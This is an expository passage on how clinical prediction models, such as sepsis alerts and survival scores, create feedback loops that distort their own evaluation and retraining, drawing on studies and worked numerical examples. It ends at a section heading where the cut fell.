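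Alerts were live at Michigan for part of this period. Kamran and colleagues doubt that the alerts distorted the results, because an earlier study that excluded hospital stays eligible for alerts found similar accuracy. If they are right, their study mainly measured how much the model relied on clinicians' ordinary behaviour. Orders prompted by alerts could enter the score in the same way, but these data don't show how often that happened.

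Version 2 seems to depend less on clinicians acting first. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran the locally fitted version with its scores hidden from staff on 198,494 visits in 2024. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order. But in the same analysis, average precision, which summarizes what share of flagged patients have sepsis across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so lactate orders probably don't explain the whole fall in AUC.

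Wong and colleagues tested version 2 with its alerts live, on 227,091 visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. Version 1, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. That comparison may overstate version 2's advantage, because its live alerts could prompt cultures and antibiotics, and so create labels that agreed with it. Version 2 had also been trained on the study's definition of sepsis. Still, its AUC at Mass General Brigham, where no alert could affect the labels, was within the range of the live results. If live alerts inflate the AUC, the effect is probably not large, although differences between hospitals could hide it.

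A model with a good AUC before Sepsis-3 onset may also alert clinicians too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, Mass General Brigham's version of the model would have given a median warning of 3.4 hours.

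Hospitals that build their own models can run into the same problem. *Development and validation of a machine learning model…* (Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Virtua Health in New Jersey. After launch, its false positive rate was 6%, compared with 30% for the commercial model already in use there. Its inputs include counts of several kinds of antibiotic, and the team checked its predictions against the billing categories assigned at the end of patients' stays. Clinicians who respond to the alert can change both the antibiotic counts and the billing categories, so stable accuracy after launch is weaker evidence that the model works than it seems.

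### Muted alerts and tired staff

Hospitals often mute a sepsis alert for some hours after it appears, so that staff don't see the same warning every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied how muting affects version 2 of the model. They used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model was running silently, and did not fit it to local patients.

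They first evaluated the model by patient, as most researchers do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay, which gave an AUC of 0.86. They then evaluated it by prediction, taking the highest score of the previous two hours at every hour of a stay and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the first analysis. Evaluation by patient hides many errors because it ignores a high score on Monday for someone who becomes septic on Thursday, even though a nurse has to deal with Monday's alert.

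When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold at 08:00, and sepsis begins at 16:30. The 08:00 alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours early, but it still mutes the system until 16:00. By noon the score may have doubled, and an alert then would have been correct and useful, but the mute blocks it. Early alerts are common. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. Tuttle and colleagues think patients who eventually develop sepsis are especially likely to have these early false alarms, so muting tends to silence the system for the patients who most need it later.

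The 0.53 figure applies to the alerts that staff would have received; the underlying scores were unchanged. A hospital might do better with a mute that ends as soon as the score rises sharply. No clinician muted any alerts in this study. In a working hospital, the mute may start when someone judges an alert to be false, so that person's response to the first alert determines whether the record contains a second.

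Muting is a response to alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop paying attention after many false alarms. Fatigue is part of the feedback loop because it changes what staff order. If the alerts in the middle column of the earlier table lose their effect and doctors go back to ordering as they would without them, positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20%. The alerts then look less accurate, which gives staff more reason to ignore them. TREWS, by contrast, looked better when staff ignored it. The direction of the effect depends on whether the label records what happened in the patient's body or is partly based on what staff ordered.

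Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained, which is direct evidence that the volume of alerts can change how a hospital uses a model. Wong and colleagues found in their 2021 count that the scores would have produced more and more alerts in the following weeks, reaching 1,504 a day across the 24 hospitals. Neither that count nor the accuracy studies tested whether staff tired of alerts order fewer cultures after one, which would alter later labels. Staff behaviour can affect the timing of an alert even without fatigue. In Houston, an alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so it could be late because the model was slow or because the ward was busy.

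### Explaining a low AUC after launch

A low AUC in a hospital with live alerts may mean that the model ranks patients badly, or that staff have prevented many of the cases it ranked highest, leaving those that are harder to rank. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools…*, showed by simulation that the second can happen. They kept a published model's scores fixed and edited the records as if clinicians had treated more of the flagged patients. The AUC fell as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective.

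This can't explain the low figures from Boston, where staff never saw the scores. It's harder to tell whether it explains those from Houston. Ostermayer and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours of an alert there, and among septic patients who had an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. Although successful treatment can't make an individual alert late, if early alerts prevented some cases, those cases would be missing from the count and late alerts would make up a larger share of the rest.

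A randomly chosen hold-out set would separate the explanations most clearly. If the model is poor, its AUC will be just as low in that group. If treatment has been preventing the cases the model ranked highest, the AUC will be higher there, and if alerts have been creating labels, it will be lower. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding scores becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on them. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

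Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the alerts on. An analyst estimates how much the model has changed the overall rate of the outcome, divides that by the share of patients flagged, and subtracts the result from the observed positive predictive value. In the TREWS example, the alert flagged 10% of 1,000 patients and prevented 24 cases, a change of −2.4 percentage points. Dividing by 10% gives −24 points, so the corrected value is 36% + 24% = 60%, which is correct. Like Sperrin and colleagues' approach, this works only if the records are complete enough to explain who got treatment. It also allows only one prediction per patient or stay, whereas Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

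Labels that depend on orders need a different check: chart review by physicians, which Wong and colleagues regard as the standard for judging automated definitions of sepsis. The reviewers would have to work without seeing the alerts and include patients both with and without culture orders.

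## Survival predictions used to withhold treatment in intensive care and cancer

A sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient more, but a bleak prognosis may lead them to treat less, especially if the treatment is scarce or seems too burdensome for a dying person. If the treatment would have worked, the prediction becomes self-fulfilling.

Some prognostic scores are meant to help doctors decide when to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In a pandemic, doctors may also reserve ventilators for patients who are likely to survive. Neither practice is necessarily wrong, since some very ill patients gain nothing from treatment. But an accurate prediction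 of survival doesn't show how much that survival depends on the treatment.

### From a 9% chance to zero

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the loop with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is costly and often causes complications, so the hospital in their example offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. The developer retrains the model on records from those years, the predicted chance drops to 0%, and the hospital continues to refuse them ECMO.

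The example is hypothetical. If the original 9% came from patients who all had ECMO, refusing it to 100 people would cause up to nine deaths. That number could grow as the machines improve. If ECMO would now save 25 of the 100, the hospital would not find out, because no transplant patient receives it.

The fall to 0% also depends on the refused patients entering the training data as deaths, which may not happen. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 58 observational studies of ECMO prognosis. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. If a developer retrained a model of this kind, the refused patients would be missing from the data. The prediction would probably stay near 9% for lack of new cases, and the refusals would continue.

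Balcarcel and colleagues also question whether the patients at highest risk have the least to gain. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but a stem-cell transplant patient with the same predicted risk may benefit from it.

### A higher AUC and 20 more deaths

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a model can harm patients without losing accuracy. In their main example, a medical centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they still receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit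 most.

The paper gives the example in words, and the numbers here are invented. There are 100 patients in each group.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, survive | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, survive | 45 | 25 |
| All survivors | 105 | 85 |
| Share of survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 105 = 57% | 60 of 85 = 71% |
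| Share of deaths with slow-growing tumours | 40 of 95 = 42% | 40 of 115 = 35% |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.68 |

With only two score levels, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares. The AUC has risen by 0.10, and 20 more people have died. Tumour growth now predicts survival better because the centre gives the two groups different care.

The general result uses one feature X with two values, such as slow or fast growth, and a model f that predicts the probability of an outcome Y = 1. Doctors treat a patient if f(X) is above a threshold λ. The model is harmful if the expected outcome of some group is worse under this rule than under the earlier policy. It is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. Since AUC measures accuracy across all patients, a beneficial model can also be self-fulfilling. For example, if nobody had received radiotherapy before,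 giving it to patients with slow-growing tumours could save lives and raise the AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one, that the new policy treats exactly one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment then changes for only one group, so the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's. Anyone who also knows the earlier policy can tell whether deployment did harm.

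| Doctors now treat patients with a high predicted chance of | Earlier policy | AUC after deployment | Deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| a good outcome, such as survival | treat everyone | higher | harmful |
| a good outcome | treat everyone | lower | beneficial |
| a good outcome | treat no one | higher | beneficial |
| a good outcome | treat no one | lower | harmful |
| a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | treat everyone | higher | beneficial |
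| a bad outcome | treat everyone | lower | harmful |
| a bad outcome | treat no one | higher | harmful |
| a bad outcome | treat no one | lower | beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is the top row. A sepsis alert that prompts effective early treatment is like the bottom row.

Under these assumptions, if a treatment helps both groups, even to different degrees, reserving it for patients with a good outlook can never lower the AUC. A hospital that takes treatment away from the other group will therefore harm those patients without seeing the AUC fall. This is true however accurate the model was on the original data.

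Van Amsterdam and colleagues also used a formula, rather than patient records, to calculate results for many combinations of treatment effect and patient mix. Harmful models kept or improved their AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The researchers advise against using the table as a routine test for new models, and offer it instead for investigating a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation.

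### Calibration gives a warning, until someone retrains

In the radiotherapy example, a calibrated model would have predicted 45% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. After deployment only 25% of them survive, so a centre that checked calibration would notice the gap even though the AUC had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a gap appears whenever the new policy changes a group's outcomes. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its prediction for each group equals that group's earlier survival rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, that prediction also equals the new survival rate, so the group's survival did not change. This means that either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment had no effect on survival. They conclude that a model calibrated in both periods is not useful for treatment decisions.

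That conclusion is too strong if anything besides the recorded outcome matters, because the theorem shows only that survival did not change. If radiotherapy had no effect on survival in patients with fast-growing tumours, withholding it would leave 45% of them alive at six months, as predicted. It would also spare 100 people the side effects, which was the centre's reason for using the model.

A loss of calibration is also hard to interpret without information about treatment. In the TREWS example, the model lost calibration because the alert prevented septic shock. To distinguish that case from the radiotherapy example, a hospital has to know whether its patients did better or worse than predicted and whether they received more or less treatment.

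Retraining then removes the warning, because a model refitted to the new records would predict 25% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and about 25% will survive as long as the centre withholds radiotherapy. The new model is well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.68. Its training data already reflect the harmful policy, so comparing the two periods shows no change. The 0% prediction in the ECMO example would also be perfectly calibrated.

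### Hospitals that used to treat some patients and not others

Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that real models use many features and that doctors have rarely treated either all patients or none. They leave both complications to later work.

The calibration argument mostly holds. A calibrated model predicts the right total number of deaths, however many features it uses. If it is calibrated in both periods and the mix of predicted risks is the same, the total can't have changed. But this doesn't prove the policy was harmless. Better nursing might have saved as many people as the policy killed, or the policy might have helped some patients and harmed others with the same predicted risk.

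The table is less robust. Suppose doctors used to treat a random half of patients with slow-growing tumours and a random half of those with fast-growing ones, but now treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second. One possible treatment, A, raises survival from 50 to 60 per 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, and from 25 to 45 per 100 with fast-growing ones. Another, B, raises it from 30 to 60 per 100 in the slow-growing group and from 25 to 35 in the fast-growing group.

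| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, survivors before | 55 | 45 |
| Slow-growing, survivors after | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing, survivors before | 35 | 30 |
| Fast-growing, survivors after | 25 | 25 |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| AUC after | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Change in total survivors | 5 fewer | 10 more |

The AUC rises in both columns, but the policy causes five deaths with treatment A and prevents ten with treatment B. When care was mixed before deployment, a rise or fall in AUC no longer shows whether a model did harm. A single example is still enough to prove the central claim that a harmful model can keep a good AUC.

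Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that FDA and European Medicines Agency guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance. They recommend that hospitals also track treatment decisions and patient outcomes, and ideally test the model in a trial that randomises care teams. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment would reveal the 20 extra deaths in the radiotherapy example, but the comparison could also be affected by unrelated changes in care.

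### What an ordinary risk score leaves out

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that most models built from ordinary patient records do not reliably estimate a person's risk either with or without a treatment, because of how developers handle past treatment.

Many developers ignore it, so their models predict risk under whatever mix of care the earlier patients received. A model from the 1990s predicted deaths among people in hospital with pneumonia, to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home because of that prediction would likely have led to more deaths. The prediction would then have been self-defeating and harmful. Since the earlier patients had all been in hospital, this case matches the sixth row of the table, where the AUC falls. The danger is an inference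 from the model's predictions, and van Geloven and colleagues report no patient who died this way.

QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. It predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, but its developers did not account for people who started statins during that time. A person may have a low score because similar people later started treatment, which lowered their risk.

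Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem. A New Zealand model called PREDICT estimates a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine. Changing only the medicine entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. The medicine is unlikely to be harming her, but people who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

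Other developers use data only from patients who had the treatment, as in the 58 ECMO studies. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was developed entirely from patients whom surgeons chose to operate on. The frail patients among them may have been stronger than their charts suggested, so the score could underestimate the risk for the frail patients whom surgeons used to turn away. Like Sperrin and colleagues, van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate risk under each treatment option.

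### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

The best real evidence on self-fulfilling prognosis concerns predictions that doctors make themselves. A patient resuscitated after a cardiac arrest may stay in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. To predict recovery, doctors test reflexes, record brain activity and measure signs of nerve damage in the blood. If recovery seems hopeless, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that nobody can learn from a mistaken prognosis here, because the patient's death makes it look correct.

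Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either were still unresponsive at discharge or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have held back some treatments. The share of the whole group that could have had a good outcome ranges from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have been saved, to 86%, if all of them could.

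To narrow that range, 38 specialists in groups of three or four reviewed the 1,431 deaths and independently estimated each patient's chances with continued treatment.

| Specialists' view of the chance of recovery | Share of the 1,431 deaths |
|---|---|
| All put it below 1% | 36% |
| At least one put it at 1% or more | 64% |
| All put it at 1% or more | 16% |
| At least one put it at 5% or more | 31% |
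| At least one put it at 10% or more | 14% |

The 64% counts every case in which even one specialist saw a 1% chance of recovery, so it does not mean that 64% of these patients would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal of treatment is common, so their judgment may itself be a product of the feedback loop. Elmer and colleagues could not check the estimates because they had no outcomes under continued treatment.

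Other researchers compare patients taken off life support with similar patients who stayed on it. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study that matched 459 people whose life support ended within three days of cardiac arrest with 1,162 others, of whom 43% survived with good brain function. It also reports an earlier estimate from *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis* (Elmer, Torres and colleagues, 2016) that 26% of patients could have survived if doctors had waited, and 16% could have survived neurologically intact. Unrecorded signs of brain damage may explain part of these differences. But early withdrawal is risky because some people wake late. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management*, late wakers made up about 13% of the patients and a third of those with a good outcome. In the first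 48 hours, a clinical examination could not distinguish them from patients with irreversible injury.

European guidelines therefore advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used differences between countries to test whether the problem remains after that. From two international trials, they took 497 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support after 72 hours, and matched as many as they could with patients in South Korea and in Italian hospitals where withdrawal is rare or absent. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

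| | Life support withdrawn | Korean matches | Italian matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two guideline signs of poor outcome: good outcome | 0% | 0 of 133 | 0 of 69 |
| At least two signs: survived with severe disability | 0% | 20 of 133 = 15% | 17 of 69 = 25% |
| All matched patients: good outcome | at most 1 patient | 55 of 298 = 18% | 43 of 166 = 26% |

For patients with two or more signs, the prediction of a poor outcome appears sound. The prediction of death is partly self-fulfilling, since every matched patient died after withdrawal while 15% to 25% of the comparison patients lived. A model trained to predict death from the trial records would therefore learn a death rate of 100% for a group in which some patients would otherwise have survived with severe disability. If its label were "poor outcome", which covers death and severe disability, the same withdrawals would not distort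 what it learns.

Where the signs were less clear, withdrawing life support may have prevented some people from recovering well, but how many is uncertain. Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients on facts such as age, time without circulation and the number of unfavourable signs, but not on how deeply unconscious they still were. Among all eligible patients, whether or not doctors had withdrawn life support, 31% to 32% had a good outcome in both settings. But if 18% of the 497 would have recovered, they would be about 90 people, or 3% of the trials' 2,768 eligible patients, and other differences between the countries could hide an effect of that size.

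Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, also support combining signs. They followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. In the first week, missing pupil and corneal reflexes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more unfavourable signs, and none of them did well. But the group is small, and even if one in six such patients could recover, a group of 16 would include no recoveries about one time in 20. The combined signs also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so most prognoses remained uncertain.

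### A score for brain haemorrhage

Bleeding in the brain is a closer parallel to a deployed model because doctors can use the ICH Score, which estimates the risk of death from facts such as age, depth of coma and size of the bleed. *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* notes that most early deaths occur because doctors withhold or withdraw life support, which makes it hard to judge how accurate such scores are. *Do not resuscitate orders and predictive models* tested three scores on 487 cases, and 35% of the patients had early do-not-resuscitate orders.

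Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015), in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, enrolled 109 patients at five hospitals who were to receive full treatment, with no new do-not-resuscitate order for the first five days. The ICH Score predicted that 50% (about 55 people) would die within 30 days, but 20% (22 people) died. About 30% of the patients had a good outcome, and another 21% had moderately severe disability.

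The gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with a score trained on data that included deaths after limited care, but the study had no comparison group. It excluded patients with an existing do-not-resuscitate order, so its participants may have been less frail than the patients whose data were used to build the score. Good hospital care may also have saved some of them. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, report that survival in an English hospital improved markedly after staff introduced a standard set of early treatments, and that a fall in early do-not-resuscitate orders accounted for the improvement. This finding is also observational, but it too suggests that limiting care may contribute to deaths.

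These studies document bleak predictions, limited treatment and the deaths that followed. Any count of the patients who would otherwise have lived is an estimate, and none of the studies retrained a model on the resulting records. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn that AI could make the problem worse by using predicted outcomes as data. A developer could reduce the risk by training on records from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. But Elmer and colleagues caution that even there, doctors may treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die.

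## Retraining an intensive-care model on records it has influenced

A developer who retrains a prognostic model treats deaths that followed its earlier predictions as ordinary training examples. Retraining once can make the next model's predictions wrong, as in the ECMO example. With repeated retraining, the predictions can cycle endlessly or converge on a wrong value, as a calculation for a single group of patients shows.

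Suppose everyone in the group has a 40% risk of dying under usual care. Doctors treat all patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, and treatment cuts the risk to 10%. The first model, fitted to records from before deployment, correctly predicts 40%. Doctors treat the whole group, 10% die, and the retrained model predicts 10%. Treatment then stops and the risk returns, as it did with the refitted sepsis alert, so the predictions alternate between 40% and 10% for as long as retraining continues. Each model matches the latest records exactly but is wrong by 30 percentage points about the next patients. If the group has 1,000 patients, 100 die in each period with treatment and 400 in each period without it, so the hospital would do better never to retrain.

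Doctors may instead respond gradually. If they treat two-thirds of the group when the predicted risk, θ, is 40%, half when it is 30%, and so on in proportion, the observed risk is 0.4 − 0.5θ. Successive models then predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually settling near 26.7%. Like the accurate forecast of 29% on the imaginary ward, this prediction matches the death rate but not the usual-care risk. It understates that risk by a third because doctors now treat 44% of the group.

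Many developers add new records to the old ones instead of replacing them. If each period contributes equally, the gradual response produces predictions of 40%, 30%, 28.3% and 27.7%, which approach the same 26.7% without the swings. Under the 30% cut-off, the predictions are 40%, 25%, 30%, 32.5% and 28%, then hover around 30% while treatment keeps stopping and starting. Liley and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found the same two patterns in a general analysis of risk scores. Repeated updating may end in a score that predicts its own effect or in one that oscillates between two values.

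### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built their theory of performative prediction around this kind of process. For a model with parameters θ, they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In the example with the gradual response, the only parameter is the predicted risk, so D(0.4) is a group in which 20% die, and D(0.2) is a group in which 30% die.

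Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error on one case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model's own deployment produces:

- PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

"Risk" here means average error and has nothing to do with the danger to a patient. Retraining does not minimise this quantity directly. At each step the developer takes the data produced by the current model, θₜ, and finds the parameters that fit those data best:

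- θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. In the example, 26.7% is stable. To find the optimum, let y be 1 for a death and 0 for survival, and use the squared error (y − θ)² as the loss. If p = 0.4 − 0.5θ is the observed death rate, then

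- PR(θ) = p(1 − p) + (p − θ)² = 0.4 − 1.3θ + 2θ²

This is lowest at θ = 1.3/4, or 32.5%. The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains when the prediction equals the death rate, because each patient either dies or survives. The other term is the squared gap between the prediction and the death rate. Raising the prediction from 26.7% to 32.5% opens a gap of almost nine percentage points, but it prompts more treatment, so fewer patients die and outcomes vary less. The total error falls as a result.

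| Predicted risk | Share treated | Observed death rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% (stable) | 44% | 26.7% | 0.196 |
| 32.5% (optimal) | 54% | 23.8% | 0.189 |
| 40% (usual-care risk) | 67% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 0.340 |

The fewest patients die in the bottom row, where the prediction is worst. If the treatment had severe side effects, the best row for patients might be higher up. Neither stability nor squared error measures deaths or side effects, so there is no reason to expect the stable or the optimal model to be best for patients. A hospital that wants everyone treated should change the treatment rule rather than rely on an inflated prediction, because doctors who see a prediction of 60% and a death rate of 10% will probably stop believing the model.

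The theory also compares models only with one another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory leaves out the case where no model is in use, so it can't define the effect of deployment. The paper shows that a prediction of usual-care risk generally does not minimise performative risk, but under certain conditions it can be stable if each retraining corrects for the effect of deployment on treatment. In the example, a successful correction would give a prediction of 40% after each retraining.

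### When repeated retraining converges

Whether the predictions settle depends mainly on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this the sensitivity, ε. If the parameters change by some amount, the data change by at most ε times that amount. They measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which for an outcome of 0 or 1 is the difference between the two death rates. In the gradual example, changing the prediction by ten points moves the death rate by five, so ε = 0.5.

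Two properties of the loss also matter. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature, so that error rises quickly as the parameters move away from the best fit. Smoothness, β, is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

- ε < γ/β

and each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1 and the factor is 0.5. This is why the distance from 26.7% halved each time. The 30% cut-off breaks the condition, because moving the prediction from just below the cut-off to just above it changes the death rate by 30 points, and no finite ε can cover that. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a starker case in which the outcome is certain to be 0 if the model predicts at least one-half, and certain to be 1 otherwise.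 Retraining then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. They also prove that if any one of the three assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never converges.

The condition applies equally to self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. In a group with a usual-care risk of 20%, doctors might hold back more treatment the higher the prediction θ, so that the death rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ. Here ε is again 0.5. Successive models predict 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and settle at 40%, twice the usual-care risk. The predictions don't swing in a way that would alert anyone, and the final model is perfectly calibrated. The squared error would be lowest if the model predicted 0%, because then only 20% would die.

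In that example the stable and optimal predictions are 40 percentage points apart. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the distance can't exceed 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Here that bound is 50 points, which is too loose to reassure a hospital. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. Those methods still need a loss that reflects what the hospital wants for its patients.

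The theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. But clinicians' responses to TREWS depended on their past experience with its alerts, so a hospital could deploy an identical model twice and get different records. The stable point would then move as retraining approached it.

### False alarms that become deaths

Real models use dozens of inputs, so nobody can calculate their long-run behaviour on paper. Researchers have instead simulated it by taking old hospital records, changing some of the labels as if a model had influenced care, and retraining on the result. The best-known of these simulations is based on an idea from *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), in which Challen, Denny and colleagues warned of self-fulfilling prognoses, particularly in systems that keep learning from new cases.

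In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this feedback loop using MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Their data covered 31,269 intensive-care stays between 1996 and 2019, each longer than 48 hours. About 10% of the patients died. The models predicted death from 47 inputs, including vital signs and laboratory results.

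In the simulation, if the model flags a patient who survived and the imaginary clinician trusts the model, the program changes that patient's label from "survived" to "died", as if the clinician had switched the patient to palliative care. All other labels stay the same. Patients whose deaths the model missed are assumed to get full treatment and die anyway. The program then updates the model on the altered records and repeats the process with the next batch.

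Adam and colleagues set each model's threshold to give an initial false positive rate of 20%, and reset it after every update to keep that rate in the available records. This reset can increase false alarms, even though it is meant to control them. Suppose that, with full treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would die and 900 would survive. The model flags 180 of the 900, and if clinicians trust it completely, all 180 die. The records now contain 720 survivors, none of whom were flagged, so the false positive rate appears to be zero. To bring it back to 20%, the team lowers the threshold until the model would flag 144 of those 720. It would now flag 324 of the original 900, or 36%. If the team uses only the newest records and the ranking of patients never changes, the actual false positive rate after n rounds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which gives 20%, 36%, 49% and 59% for the first four rounds.

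The AUC stays the same in this calculation because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adam and colleagues found a similar result with a logistic regression. They shuffled the records to remove any trend over time, trained the model on 10% of them, updated it with 70%, and tested it on the remaining 20%, whose labels the program never altered. Over about 50 updates, the AUC held steady while the false positive rate kept rising and calibration got worse.

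In a test that kept the records in order of year and used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the loop lowered the AUC as well. Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on data up to 1997, but with the loop it did worse. A hospital whose patients and equipment are changing therefore has reasons both to update its model and to leave it alone. The damage can also be temporary. On a simple artificial data set, performance fell and later recovered as correctly labelled cases accumulated.

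### Trust and the method of updating

Complete trust is an extreme assumption, so Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgement, with false positive rates from 1% to 20%. The model's false positive rate rose considerably more slowly when clinicians trusted it less. The model's initial error rate mattered much more than the clinicians' error rate.

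In another version, trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but not with the random forest. The simulation measured the false positive rate on the original training data. The random forest's threshold rose quickly during updating, which lowered its false positive rate on those data, so the simulated clinicians kept trusting it. Real clinicians would not have uncorrupted records to test the model on, and they might judge it by the deaths they saw. Each death after a false alarm would then look like a correct prediction and increase their trust.

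The choice of data for each update also made a large difference. The false positive rate rose fastest when the developer took a single small training step using only the newest batch. Refitting the model on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. Using all the records, including those from before deployment, gave the smallest increase. An earlier study of the same hospital by Nestor and colleagues had recommended refitting on the past year because that method adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. A method that helps a model adapt to changes it didn't cause can therefore make a feedback loop worse, and a developer who sees accuracy fall may not know which is the cause.

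### Detecting the loop and discarding records

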